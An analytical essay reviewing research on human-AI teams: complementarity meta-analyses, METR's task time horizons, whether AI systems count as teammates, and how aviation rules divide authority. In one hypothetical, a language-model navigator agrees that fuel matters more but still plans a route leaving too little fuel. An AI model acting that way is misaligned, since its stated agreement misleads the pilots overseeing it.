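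The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Where participants saw explanations from the AI but never learned the correct answer, the combination did clearly worse than the better member alone (−0.31). Where they had both explanations and correct answers, the estimate was positive (+0.30), though still compatible with no gain. No experiment had varied only this feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, a radiologist plausibly needs to find out whose judgments were correct to learn when to overrule an AI system.

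### Experiments with newer AI systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, meaning they did not produce text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculating. They obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35).

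The negative figure comes from the 171 results for which the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and these experiments may differ from the rest. Humans checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the newest models. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis of such factors exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from others in other ways too.

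*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured the quantities in the 100-case example. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On the main test set, the AI was right in 68.9 per cent of cases, and the majority of the people who answered were right in 49.9 per cent. The majority were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9 per cent of cases, so when just one side was right, it was the AI about three times in four.

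The researchers then used a rule that chose the human or AI answer according to how confident each was. This scored 69.3 per cent, only 0.4 points above the AI alone, although perfect choices would have added nearly nine points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the rule did not pick out the cases in which people would have helped. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap. On one set of 717 items, no combination beat the better AI model's 53.4 per cent, although perfect choices would have scored 70.4 per cent.

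*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a positive result from a stock-management experiment. Participants who made the final decisions after seeing a language model's proposals scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements. Even the human-only participants had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so the comparison shows what people and a language model add to each other when both already have a good tool.

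### The complementarity framework

If choosing between two complete answers is so difficult, giving each member a different part of the work may be more promising. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for this in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. They divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and add a coordination layer that determines how these fit together.

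In reasoning, the AI checks for inconsistencies, proposes alternatives and tracks the stated goals, while people supply context and weigh competing values. In memory, the AI retrieves past cases and tracks who knows what, and people check whether the information is accurate and still applies. In attention, the AI watches large streams of data without tiring, and people deal with unusual events. People also design the team, including who may decide what and when to pass a case to someone else.

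Gonzalez and colleagues' framework sets a stricter standard for complementarity than most experiments do. A human-AI team must achieve a result that neither a human team nor an AI team could better. For the X-rays, this means comparing the radiologist-AI pair with two radiologists, with two different AI systems, and with each member alone. Another AI system that catches many of the first system's errors could make the radiologist's second opinion unnecessary, even where it is useful now.

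One of their examples is a bank where an AI system scores loan applications and human officers decide the borderline ones. This improves accuracy only if the officers are better than the AI at borderline cases, which is not obvious. Xu and colleagues found that on the questions where the AI was least confident, unaided people were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the AI 37.7 per cent. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers before giving their own, they were right 38.3 per cent of the time, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions, not because they caught mistakes. Experienced loan officers might do much better than people recruited online, but a bank would have to test this before relying on it.

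Some of the framework's claims are about ability, such as the claim that people handle unfamiliar situations better than AI. Further experiments could overturn these claims, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. Other claims don't depend on ability, so higher test scores for AI would not refute them. For example, Gonzalez and colleagues hold that people must keep ethical authority in consequential decisions because an AI system can't bear responsibility for harm.

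### Do people decide and plan best?

The National Academies committee assigned key decisions and adaptive planning to people because it thought people did them best. Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University, is firmer about medicine. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, she says it is essential that a human makes decisions about diagnosis and treatment, and that she never wants this to change. Her view could rest on values as well as ability, but the committee's claim about ability can be tested.

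*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to measure difficulty. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long a model works.

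GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original data showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update, which added much longer tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the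 human task times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These results bear on planning because METR's long tasks require a model to revise its plan as it works, not just complete many short tasks in a row. A typical one is to repair a complex program in which each correction reveals another problem. AI systems can now do this in software on tasks that would take a skilled person hours, so people can no longer claim adaptive planning as a general human strength.

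The result doesn't directly apply to the aircraft crew. A navigator that succeeded half the time would be useless. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99 per cent reliability because it would need many more tasks to measure them. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. The human testers had little background knowledge of the tasks, so a colleague who already knew the project would probably have been faster.

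AI systems do less well on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Within a year, however, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on test design. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two strongest models available, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

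As of late 2026, the committee's premise holds for only some kinds of decision, so designers can't use it to assign a whole category such as "planning" to people. They would have to compare people and AI on the particular decision, such as whether to abandon a target when fuel is low, with the information and time the crew would have.

### If the AI is stronger at most subtasks

Suppose the AI that reads X-rays improves until it is right in 95 of 100 cases, while the radiologist is still right in 80. Both are right in 78 cases, only the radiologist in 2, only the AI in 17 and neither in 3. To beat the AI, the team now has to choose correctly in more than 17 of the 19 disagreements, and even perfect choices would add only two correct answers. If the radiologist overruled the AI in every disagreement, the team would get 15 fewer cases right than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026)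 concludes from earlier experiments that where the AI was already stronger at decisions with checkable answers, adding a person repeatedly made the result worse unless the designers had planned the collaboration carefully.

A better AI can still benefit the pair. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers tried to make a program run faster with the help of either an older or a newer Claude model. Those using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what those using the older one achieved in eight. But both groups paired people with an AI, so the gain doesn't show how much the people contributed.

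One argument for keeping the weaker human member is that some errors are more serious than others. Suppose the task in the original example with 25 disagreements is setting drug doses instead of reading X-rays. In the 10 cases that only the human gets right, the AI would give a fatal overdose, and in the 15 that only the AI gets right, the human would give slightly too little. A team that catches all 10 overdoses but accepts the AI's better dose in only 4 of the other 15 cases scores 84, one below the AI alone, but it is still the better team because it prevents all 10 fatal overdoses. The formal definition allows for this if the loss counts a fatal error as worse than a minor one, but a simple accuracy score does not.

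People may also know something that the AI doesn't. A pilot who hears on the radio that a runway has closed can correct an AI navigator that is otherwise better at planning routes, but the pilot loses this advantage once the AI receives the same radio reports. The need for overlapping roles is a more lasting reason to keep people involved. A crew needs somebody who can take over when the AI fails, and a person who never plans routes will gradually lose the ability to do so. Keeping that person in practice may reduce the team's performance somewhat when the AI is working normally.

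These arguments support human checks where the AI's errors are dangerous and a person can recognise them, human input where the AI lacks information, and human practice where the AI might fail. None of them justifies giving people the final word on every important decision. The claim that only a person can bear responsibility would still apply even if the AI were better at everything. It is a reason to make someone answerable for the flight, but it doesn't show that this person should replace the navigator's altitude limit with a worse one.

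## When an AI system counts as a team member

An AI system can improve a team's results without belonging to the team, just as a better camera can. Researchers have distinguished members from tools by the system's function in the team, its degree of agency, or whether people regard it as a teammate.

### Function, agency and perception

The National Academies committee's definition of a team implies that an AI system is a member if it has its own role and works interdependently with the others toward their common goal, regardless of what goes on inside the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "interdependently". A loose reading requires only that somebody needs the system's output, while a strict reading also requires the system and the people to adjust their work to each other.

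In their review, O'Neill and colleagues add a test of agency, the capacity to choose and start actions toward a goal. They use a ten-level scale of automation. At the four lowest levels, the machine at most suggests an action, and they do not count it as autonomous. At level five, it carries out its suggestion once a person approves, and at level six, it acts unless a person stops it in time. They call these two levels partial autonomy and levels seven to ten high autonomy.

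*An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) defines a machine as "teammate-like" to the extent that a person sees it as a teammate and not just as an instrument. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) describes the questionnaire Wynne and Lyons developed, in which people rate a machine on six dimensions: its capacity to act, its goodwill, how far its work and theirs depend on each other, its attention to the relationship, the richness of its communication, and whether it seems to have a mind and a shared mental model.

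| Case | Function | Agency | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Only on a very loose reading | No | Rarely |
| Face-recognition aid at a border gate | On the loose reading only | Only if it operates the gate | Depends on the officer |
| Search dog | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| AI agent planning a search | Yes | Yes | Depends on the searchers |

An accountant may need a calculator all day, but the calculator has no role of its own and starts nothing by itself. Someone fond of it could still call it a teammate, and the perception test gives no grounds for disagreeing.

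The face-recognition aid is harder to classify. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes an aid that compares a traveller's face with their identity documents at an airport checkpoint and recommends "match" or "mismatch", which an officer then approves or vetoes. The aid passes the loose test of function because the officer needs its output, but fails the strict one because it does the same thing whatever the officer does. Under the agency test, it has no autonomy if the officer reads "match" and opens the gate by hand, but partial autonomy if the officer presses "approve" and the aid opens the gate. It seems odd for membership to depend on this difference, since the officer's work is almost the same in both cases. Cohen and colleagues note that such systems already match faces better than people do, but greater accuracy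 does not make the aid more of a colleague.

The search dog passes all three tests because it has a role, responds to its handler, and chooses its own path when it follows a scent.

AI agents available in 2026 have enough agency to pass O'Neill's test in most uses, but their function varies. An agent passes even the strict test of function if it plans the search for a missing hiker, sends volunteers to different areas and changes the plan as they report back. If the same agent spends a night translating a manual, it works alone without adjusting to anybody. Groom (2008), in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, calls a machine in this position a "task completer".

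Membership therefore depends on a system's role in a particular team, and the same AI model can be a member of one team and a tool in another. The strict test of function gives the most sensible answers in these four cases. Agency matters indirectly to this test, because a system that can't choose between actions can't adjust to its teammates.

### When people see a machine as a teammate

People form teams with machines fairly readily. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), a study with 56 participants, people who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to feel that they were in a team with it. Giving the person and the computer a common team identity without this dependence did not have the same effect. In *Is it me or is it us*, an experiment with 94 participants, people felt more like part of a team with a partly autonomous agent than with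 an agent that had no autonomy. They also saw the partly autonomous agent's role as more distinct and their work with it as more interdependent.

Both results suggest that people's perceptions partly follow function and agency. But perceptions also vary with factors unrelated to the work. *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as a human-like teammate than an instrumental tool?* describes a study in which participants read simulated conversations between a user and an AI system in a phone app. They were more likely to rate the AI as a humanlike teammate if they had seen more conversations, disliked robots less or were more trusting in general. Groom cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Half developed some social relationship with it, and some arranged "play dates" so that several Roombas could clean together.

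Polite behaviour is also an unreliable sign. Cohen and colleagues note that people may say "please" to a machine, or avoid criticising it, and later describe it as an inanimate object. They distinguish such individual perceptions from "teamness", a property of the whole team. In their account, teamness grows as people and AI produce results that nobody can separate into individual contributions. An officer who approves every "match" adds nothing to the aid's answer, so the pair has little teamness even if the officer thinks of the aid as a colleague. Teamness is hard to measure because it is hard to prove that a result can't be separated into individual contributions.

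Perception is still worth measuring because it affects how people work. Demir, McNeese and Cooke report that crews who were told their human pilot was synthetic planned less. But if the navigator sends altitude limits late, the aircraft will fly at the wrong height even if the crew sees the navigator as only an instrument.

### Groom and Nass on what machines lack

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, then at Stanford University, made a well-known case against robot teammates in 2007. The following is a rough summary, in which the part about conversation comes from Groom's 2008 paper.

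1. Successful teammates share a goal and mental models, put the group's needs before their own, see their interdependence as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other.
2. A team may never accept a member who doesn't meet these requirements, or may reject that member when problems arise.
3. People need conversation to find out whether a teammate meets them. Each side has to work out what the other means and check that they agree.
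4. Robots can't hold such conversations, and they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self.
5. Robots will therefore probably fail as teammates, and designers should consider other roles for them.

Groom gives the example of a robot that enters a burning building and destroys itself. Fear of injury would normally stop a human rescuer from doing this, and teammates rely on that fear without discussing it. They are likely to feel betrayed by a robot that destroys itself when the team needs it.

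Nass had earlier found that people readily team up with computers. The two results are compatible because someone may accept a computer as a teammate in a short laboratory session but reject it after a dangerous mistake.

McCarthy lists several researchers who replied that what robots lacked reflected the limits of current machines, not of machines as such. Groom wrote in 2008 that no robot had come close to full conversation, but that is no longer a safe assumption about systems built on large language models. Her standard also doesn't require a human mind, since she allowed that a robot might "fake" mental models if something in it did the same job and looked like a mental model to people.

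As AI systems get better at conversation, it becomes harder to assume that people can check a teammate by talking to it. A navigator built on a language model may agree that fuel matters more than the last target but still plan a route that reaches that target and leaves too little fuel. The pilot learns something from the navigator's agreement, but also has to watch which waypoints it sends.

Groom and Nass's list of requirements is their weakest premise for deciding whether a machine is a team member, because it describes successful teammates. Many people who are undoubtedly on a team distrust their colleagues or resent depending on them. It is also unclear how a requirement to put the group's needs first applies to a system that may have no needs of its own. Groom and Nass give good reasons to expect trouble in teams with machines, but that trouble would not stop them from being teams.

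### Shneiderman's argument for tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the word "teammate". *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, starts with what he calls "Nass's fallacy", the inference that because people respond socially to robots, designers should make robots social or humanlike. His own argument can be put in five steps.

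1. The word "teammate" encourages designers to copy human abilities.
2. Computers are most useful where they differ from people, for instance in their huge databases and superhuman sensors.
3. Designers who think of teammates will therefore tend to build less effective machines.
4. Computers are never morally or legally responsible, and a word that suggests otherwise obscures who is.
5. Designers should therefore build "supertools" and "tele-bots", which people control even when much of the operation is automatic.

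Shneiderman supports the claim about design with the example of a rescue robot that interpreted its own video and sent the operator written messages about what it was "seeing". The operator would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. On responsibility, he notes that the US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned vehicles" to "remotely piloted vehicles" to make clear who answers for them. He also holds that people are the creative force in any work with computers. This is a claim about ability, and it is less secure than the one about responsibility.

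McCarthy reports the common reply that Shneiderman confuses "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A designer can want a machine that coordinates with people without wanting one that resembles them. This answers the claim that thinking of machines as teammates must lead designers to imitate humans, but not the claim that it often does. The example of one rescue robot isn't enough to establish how often this happens. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups of designers the same task, asking one for a teammate and the other for a tool, and comparing the results.

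Critics also say that the tool camp chooses examples that are too simple, such as cameras and satellite navigation. Shneiderman's example of the da Vinci surgical robot has the same weakness. The surgeon guides its instruments from a console, so the robot has no role of its own and would fail the strict test of function. The example shows only that some advanced machines are not teammates, which nobody disputes.

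An AI system can be a team member even though it can't be held liable. A search dog can't be held liable either, but it is still a member of its team, and its handler answers for it. Designers should therefore not let the word "teammate" hide who answers for an AI member's errors.

The tool and teammate camps sometimes recommend nearly the same design. McCarthy quotes the tool camp's rule for operators as "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". Johnson and colleagues, who think in terms of teamwork, gave their robot's operator much the same controls for the hose task. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate between "tool" and "teammate" sterile and propose "sidekick" instead. Shneiderman distrusts that word for the same reasons he distrusts "teammate".

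People still disagree about machines that start actions themselves. An operator can't choose and start every step when an agent replans a search while the searchers are walking. Shneiderman's rule would require a slower agent or a person who approves whole plans, and the searchers might reasonably prefer either option. But if they let the agent replan by itself, they need it to do more than a tool does, such as warn them before it changes their route.

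### What a machine must do to be a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) tries to identify what a machine would need to be a team member. It starts with people, arguing that to carry out a joint activity they must agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share.

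The Basic Compact is an agreement to work together that is usually unspoken and needs constant renewal. Each party puts the joint work ahead of some of its own short-term goals, corrects misunderstandings when it notices them, and signals before dropping out. Drivers have a compact of this kind to follow the rules of the road. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may break it, but turns on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car is no longer predictable.

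The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. A machine that is a team player keeps to the compact and warns its teammates when it can't do its part. It models their intentions well enough to notice when they are in trouble. It behaves predictably, accepts direction, makes its own status and plans obvious, and understands the signals that others give. It can also negotiate goals and treat every plan as provisional. It helps direct attention to what matters and limits the time and effort that coordination takes.

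Aircraft automation shows why timely warnings matter. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late. A good human copilot would mention that the aircraft was getting harder to hold level. To know when to say so, the copilot has to judge the situation and what the captain has already noticed.

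Some of the challenges are easier for current AI systems than for those of 2004. A system that understands ordinary language can discuss a change of goals, which the earlier planning software could not. But predictability may have become harder to achieve. Klein and colleagues warned that a more adaptable machine could be less predictable, and that operators might hesitate to adapt to a machine that was adapting to them. Lou and colleagues' navigator has this fault, because it changes its priorities halfway through a mission.

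Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, require only that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it easily. Later lists are longer. Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, say that an AI member should also help colleagues who fall behind and ask for help in situations it can't handle, and that it and its colleagues should watch for each other's mistakes. They recommend closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it, but note that nobody had yet studied its effects in human-AI teams. It might prevent errors with a drug dose but be a nuisance elsewhere.

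Klein and colleagues replied to the sceptics that no machine then in existence or on the horizon could fully enter the compact that people have with each other. But they thought machines might eventually become members "in the way a young child or a novice can be", taking words too literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuances. Teams of people accept novices by giving them suitable work and watching them more closely. This kind of membership doesn't require equality or every item on Groom and Nass's list.

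### The teams in 54 studies

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined what researchers have called a human-AI team. They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the term in the title or keywords. They discarded 111 papers that used it only to refer to the performance of a system with people and AI in it, without describing the set-up further. Of the papers they kept, 57 reported experiments. Four of these experiments had no AI in them, and the remaining 53 papers contained 54 studies.

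Hughes and Habli classified the studies with a scheme that psychologists had published in 2012 for human teams. One part of it covers the work each member does, which can be managing others, advising them, serving a customer, negotiating, physical action, or solving problems with or without a definite answer. The other part describes the whole team by six features:

- **Interdependence** is pooled, sequential, reciprocal or intensive.
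- **Roles** are "functional" if members can't replace each other and "divisional" if each could do every part.
- **Leadership** lies with someone outside the team, with one member, with members in turn, or with several at once.
- **Communication** passes through a central member, up and down a hierarchy, or freely between everyone.
- **Location** is shared, separate or mixed.
- **Life span** is a single event or a long period.

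Location and life span were hard to apply to software, so Hughes and Habli left them out when they grouped the studies. They put studies in the same cluster only if the other four features were identical.

Most teams paired one human with one AI system. These pairs made up 34 of the 58 combinations of people and AI, a count that includes two combinations from each of four papers. The most common field of application was games (10 papers), followed by classification (eight) and aviation, military or space work (seven). In 20 papers the team's goal was to win a game. People managed others in 20 studies and advised in four, while AI systems advised in 32 and managed in two. No study had pooled interdependence, which is the kind the drones and helicopter have when they search separate squares of sea.

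Five clusters contained at least three studies each. The names are Hughes and Habli's, and "equanimity" seems to mean equality.

| Type of team | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership and communication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | 2 | Sequential | Functional | One leader, hierarchical | AI suggests a label for a photograph and a person decides |
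| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | 3 or more | Intensive | Functional | Shared, free | Human pilot and photographer with an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | 2 | Reciprocal | Functional | One leader, hierarchical | Cooking game in which each player controls different steps |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | 2 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Shared, free | Two players on the same side in a football game with cars |
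| Group equanimity | 3 | 3 or more | Intensive | Divisional | Shared, free | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

In the other 12 studies, two combinations appeared twice each and eight appeared only once. In one of those eight, a single person taught five drones how to move.

The classification has some weak points. Only one of the two researchers coded the studies, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The coding of roles is also questionable. Hughes and Habli define roles as divisional when every member could do every part, and they say that in AI-assistant teams both members could technically do the whole task alone. Yet they code these roles as functional, partly because only the human is allowed to decide, which is a difference in permission rather than ability. The search also missed papers that used only an older term such as "human-autonomy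 team", including many of the experiments with the synthetic pilot.

### Why a strict definition excludes nearly half the studies

Hughes and Habli then compared the clusters with Berretta and colleagues' definition, in which the AI acts as a team member and has "unique and complementary capabilities". In the 18 AI-assistant studies, the AI recommends and a person who could have done the task alone decides, so it is hard to say how the AI is more than a tool. In the seven equanimity studies, the human and the AI do the same job, so their roles are not unique. Excluding both groups removes 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 per cent.

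This figure covers only the five main clusters. Hughes and Habli's data include five more studies with interchangeable roles, so excluding all such studies would remove 30, or 56 per cent.

Excluding AI assistants fits the strict test of function, at least where the AI gives one recommendation and never responds to what the person does. Excluding teams with interchangeable roles is harder to justify, because it would also exclude a rowing crew and two players who pass a ball back and forth, even though the players constantly adjust to each other. It seems better to drop the requirement of unique capabilities than to say that these players are not a team. Without that requirement, the definition would exclude at most the 18 assistant studies, a third of the total.

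Hughes and Habli themselves ask whether a framework made for human teams is too restrictive. They note that one could interpret interdependence loosely enough to include a calculator or an automatic light, but doubt this would help anybody.

Because the clusters differ, a finding about one may not hold for another. A good way for a person and an AI to share leadership in the football game, for example, would be of little use to an officer at a border gate, who has sole authority over the decision. Nearly all the systems in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis resembled those in the AI-assistant cluster, so the results may not apply to an aircraft crew whose members each do a different job.

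Hughes and Habli infer these limits from how the teams were organised and did not compare the studies' results. Some findings may carry over, since a person who stops checking a reliable aid at a gate might also stop checking a reliable navigator. Researchers could test this by keeping the AI and the task the same and changing only who leads, or whether the members can exchange roles.

The gap matters most for the seven equanimity studies, in which the AI's role was interchangeable with a person's. These studies used video games, a quiz, coursework and a simulated moon landing, so they can't show how such an arrangement would work where a mistake could kill someone.

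Hughes and Habli propose a checklist of twelve questions for reporting experiments, to make studies easier to compare. Three questions cover the number of human and AI members, the field of application and the team's goal. Another three cover what the people do, what the AI does and how they interact. The rest cover the six features of the whole team.

Most of the answers are easy for the photography crew. It has two people and one AI system, each with a job the others can't take over, and they all communicate directly. Leadership is harder to classify. Hughes and Habli coded a crew of this kind as having shared leadership because each member leads part of the task, but if the pilot can overrule the navigator on altitude, one could equally say the pilot leads. Asking separately who can overrule whom would remove the ambiguity. It would also help to ask whether the "AI" was a script, a language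 model or a hidden human.

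## Agency and authority within the team

The pilot in the photography crew has authority over the navigator if the pilot can reject an altitude limit and the navigator has to accept this. This authority depends on the crew's rules, not on how capable the navigator is or who would be blamed for a crash. People often confuse these things when they debate AI team members, so it helps to define five notions separately.

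| Notion | Meaning | A case where it comes apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The capacity to choose and start actions toward a goal | An AI navigator works out a better route unasked, but can't use it until the pilot agrees |
| Autonomy | The ability to keep working without help or instructions when conditions change | An underwater drone steers around obstacles for a month without contact, but has no say in what it surveys |
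| Authority | The power to decide without another member's approval | A safety cut-out stops a factory press when a hand comes near, though it makes no plans and answers to nobody |
| Task responsibility | Having a particular task as one's job | A photographer has to get the pictures, but only the pilot can decide on another pass |
| Accountability | Having to answer for an outcome, morally, professionally or in law | A head of surgery answers for an operation that a colleague planned and performed |

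Agency and autonomy are abilities that engineers can build and test. A crew or its employer assigns authority and task responsibility, and can change them quickly without changing the software. Accountability depends partly on institutions outside the team, such as courts and licensing bodies.

A more capable system therefore doesn't gain authority automatically, but it can shift power within a team even if the rules stay the same. Lou and colleagues point out that AI agents can flatten a team's hierarchy and redistribute expertise even when people control the agents' tasks and goals. For example, if the photographer can ask the navigator directly about fuel and weather, the pilot's opinion will probably count for less. It seems best to call this influence rather than authority, because the navigator still can't decide anything without approval.

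Lou and colleagues also note that an AI system can't be entirely responsible for its decisions, which makes it unclear how a team should divide responsibility. Giving a machine authority may leave a person answerable for decisions they did not make.

### The European scale of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper that prepares companies for future rules on machine learning in aviation. EASA defines authority as a team member's ability to make a decision without the other member's approval. It sorts AI systems into six levels by what they do and how much authority the user keeps. Most of the examples below come from the paper.

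| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | A display predicts where other aircraft will be |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the user make a decision | Full | The system suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically, with the user directing its decisions | Full | The system lands the aircraft, but the pilot can break off the landing |
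| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, with the user supervising | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares the work with a human pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in for safety | Limited, after an alert | An operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable | A drone makes deliveries that nobody monitors |

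The user first gives up some authority between Level 2A and Level 2B. At Level 2A, the system helps the user achieve their own goal. Its designers fix in advance which tasks it does and when, and the user can check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and exchange tasks as the situation changes, which requires good communication. The system makes some decisions in "relative independence", and the user no longer checks every decision but can still intervene in any action.

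In EASA's example of a descent, the AI system manages the speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies) and leaves the throttle alone. In the photography crew, a Level 2A navigator might propose a lower speed to save fuel, then slow the aircraft once the pilot agreed. A Level 2B navigator could slow it without asking, and the pilot could speed it up again.

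EASA holds the user accountable for the operation at both Level 2A and Level 2B, so the step to 2B gives the machine some authority but no accountability. If a virtual co-pilot chooses a dangerously low speed, the human pilot is accountable for it, perhaps after having only seconds to notice. EASA's paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects that guidance for Level 3 will have to consider how a transfer of authority affects accountability.

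The boundary between 2A and 2B is less clear than it appears in the table. In the landing example, the system can decide to continue, and the aircraft lands unless the pilot intervenes. The system has then made a decision without approval, which is authority under EASA's definition, yet EASA credits the pilot with full authority. Approving a decision before it takes effect and overriding it afterwards are different powers. The pilot can override the system's decision, but the system doesn't need the pilot's approval. A description of an AI team member's authority should therefore state both whether its decisions need approval and whether they can be overridden.

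EASA based the scale on a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. In their model, automation can take over four functions that correspond to stages of human thinking: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. Each function can have its own degree of automation. For instance, a navigation system might detect obstacles by itself but only suggest ways around them. A later research project, HARVIS, separated functions in which the machine supports a person from those it performs automatically. EASA then divided the automatic functions by whether the user directs, supervises or safeguards them, or is not involved.

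Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job up to handing it to a computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anybody. O'Neill and colleagues define autonomy with a ten-level scale that follows the same pattern. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) report in *Human control of AI systems* that Sheridan later described his scale as a rudimentary idea for thinking about machines, which he had not intended as a guideline.

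EASA's single scale is easier to use than separate ratings for four functions, but less detailed. A system gets the highest level that any of its functions reaches and keeps it throughout operation. A virtual co-pilot would be Level 2B even on a flight where the human pilot made every decision. A crew also needs to know how much authority the system has at the moment, but the level only shows how much it can have.

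### Must team members have equal authority?

The National Academies committee held that people and AI systems don't need equal authority to form a team. The argument for this view has four steps.

1. Human crews have captains, and they are still teams.
2. Who controls whom is a separate question from who belongs to the team.
3. Authority can shift between members as the task changes.
4. Unequal authority therefore doesn't stop a group from being a team.

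Human crews have captains, but the inequality between a captain and a first officer is limited. Both are qualified pilots, and the first officer can object to an order, report the captain afterwards and perhaps become a captain next year. The operator of an AI navigator, by contrast, can retrain it, replace it or switch it off. The example of the captain shows that a team can tolerate some inequality, but not that it can tolerate unlimited inequality.

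A team member probably needs at least enough discretion to adjust its work to what the others do. A surgical robot lacks this if the surgeon controls its every movement. Very little discretion may be enough, since a search dog has enough when it chooses its path along a scent.

A comparison supports the claim that control is separate from membership. Suppose the photography crew's pilot has the final say on altitude on Monday, and the navigator has it on Tuesday. The crew is the same team on both days, because the same three members do the same jobs, depend on each other and want the same pictures. Control affects membership only in extreme cases, such as if the pilot ignored everything the navigator sent. The flight would then no longer depend on the navigator, which would no longer really be a member of the team.

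Authority can also shift during a task, and the National Academies committee describes two ways to arrange this. In adaptive automation, the system changes how much it controls, for example when a person's performance drops. In adaptable automation, the person makes the change. The few studies comparing the two have generally found that adaptable automation is better for workload and performance and that people prefer it. However, a very busy operator may have no time to make the change.

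The ability to shift authority is itself a kind of authority. A navigator that can take control of the altitude whenever it judges the pilot to be overloaded has much more authority than one that gets control only when the pilot hands it over.

Handing control back to a person can fail too, because people who rely on automation are often unprepared to take over. A pilot who suddenly has to control the altitude again after an hour of thinking about something else has the authority to act but may not know what to do.

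The argument does not depend on the premise that authority shifts, because a ship's crew is still a team when the captain is always in command. The premise is useful mainly to designers, who can give different members final authority over different decisions.

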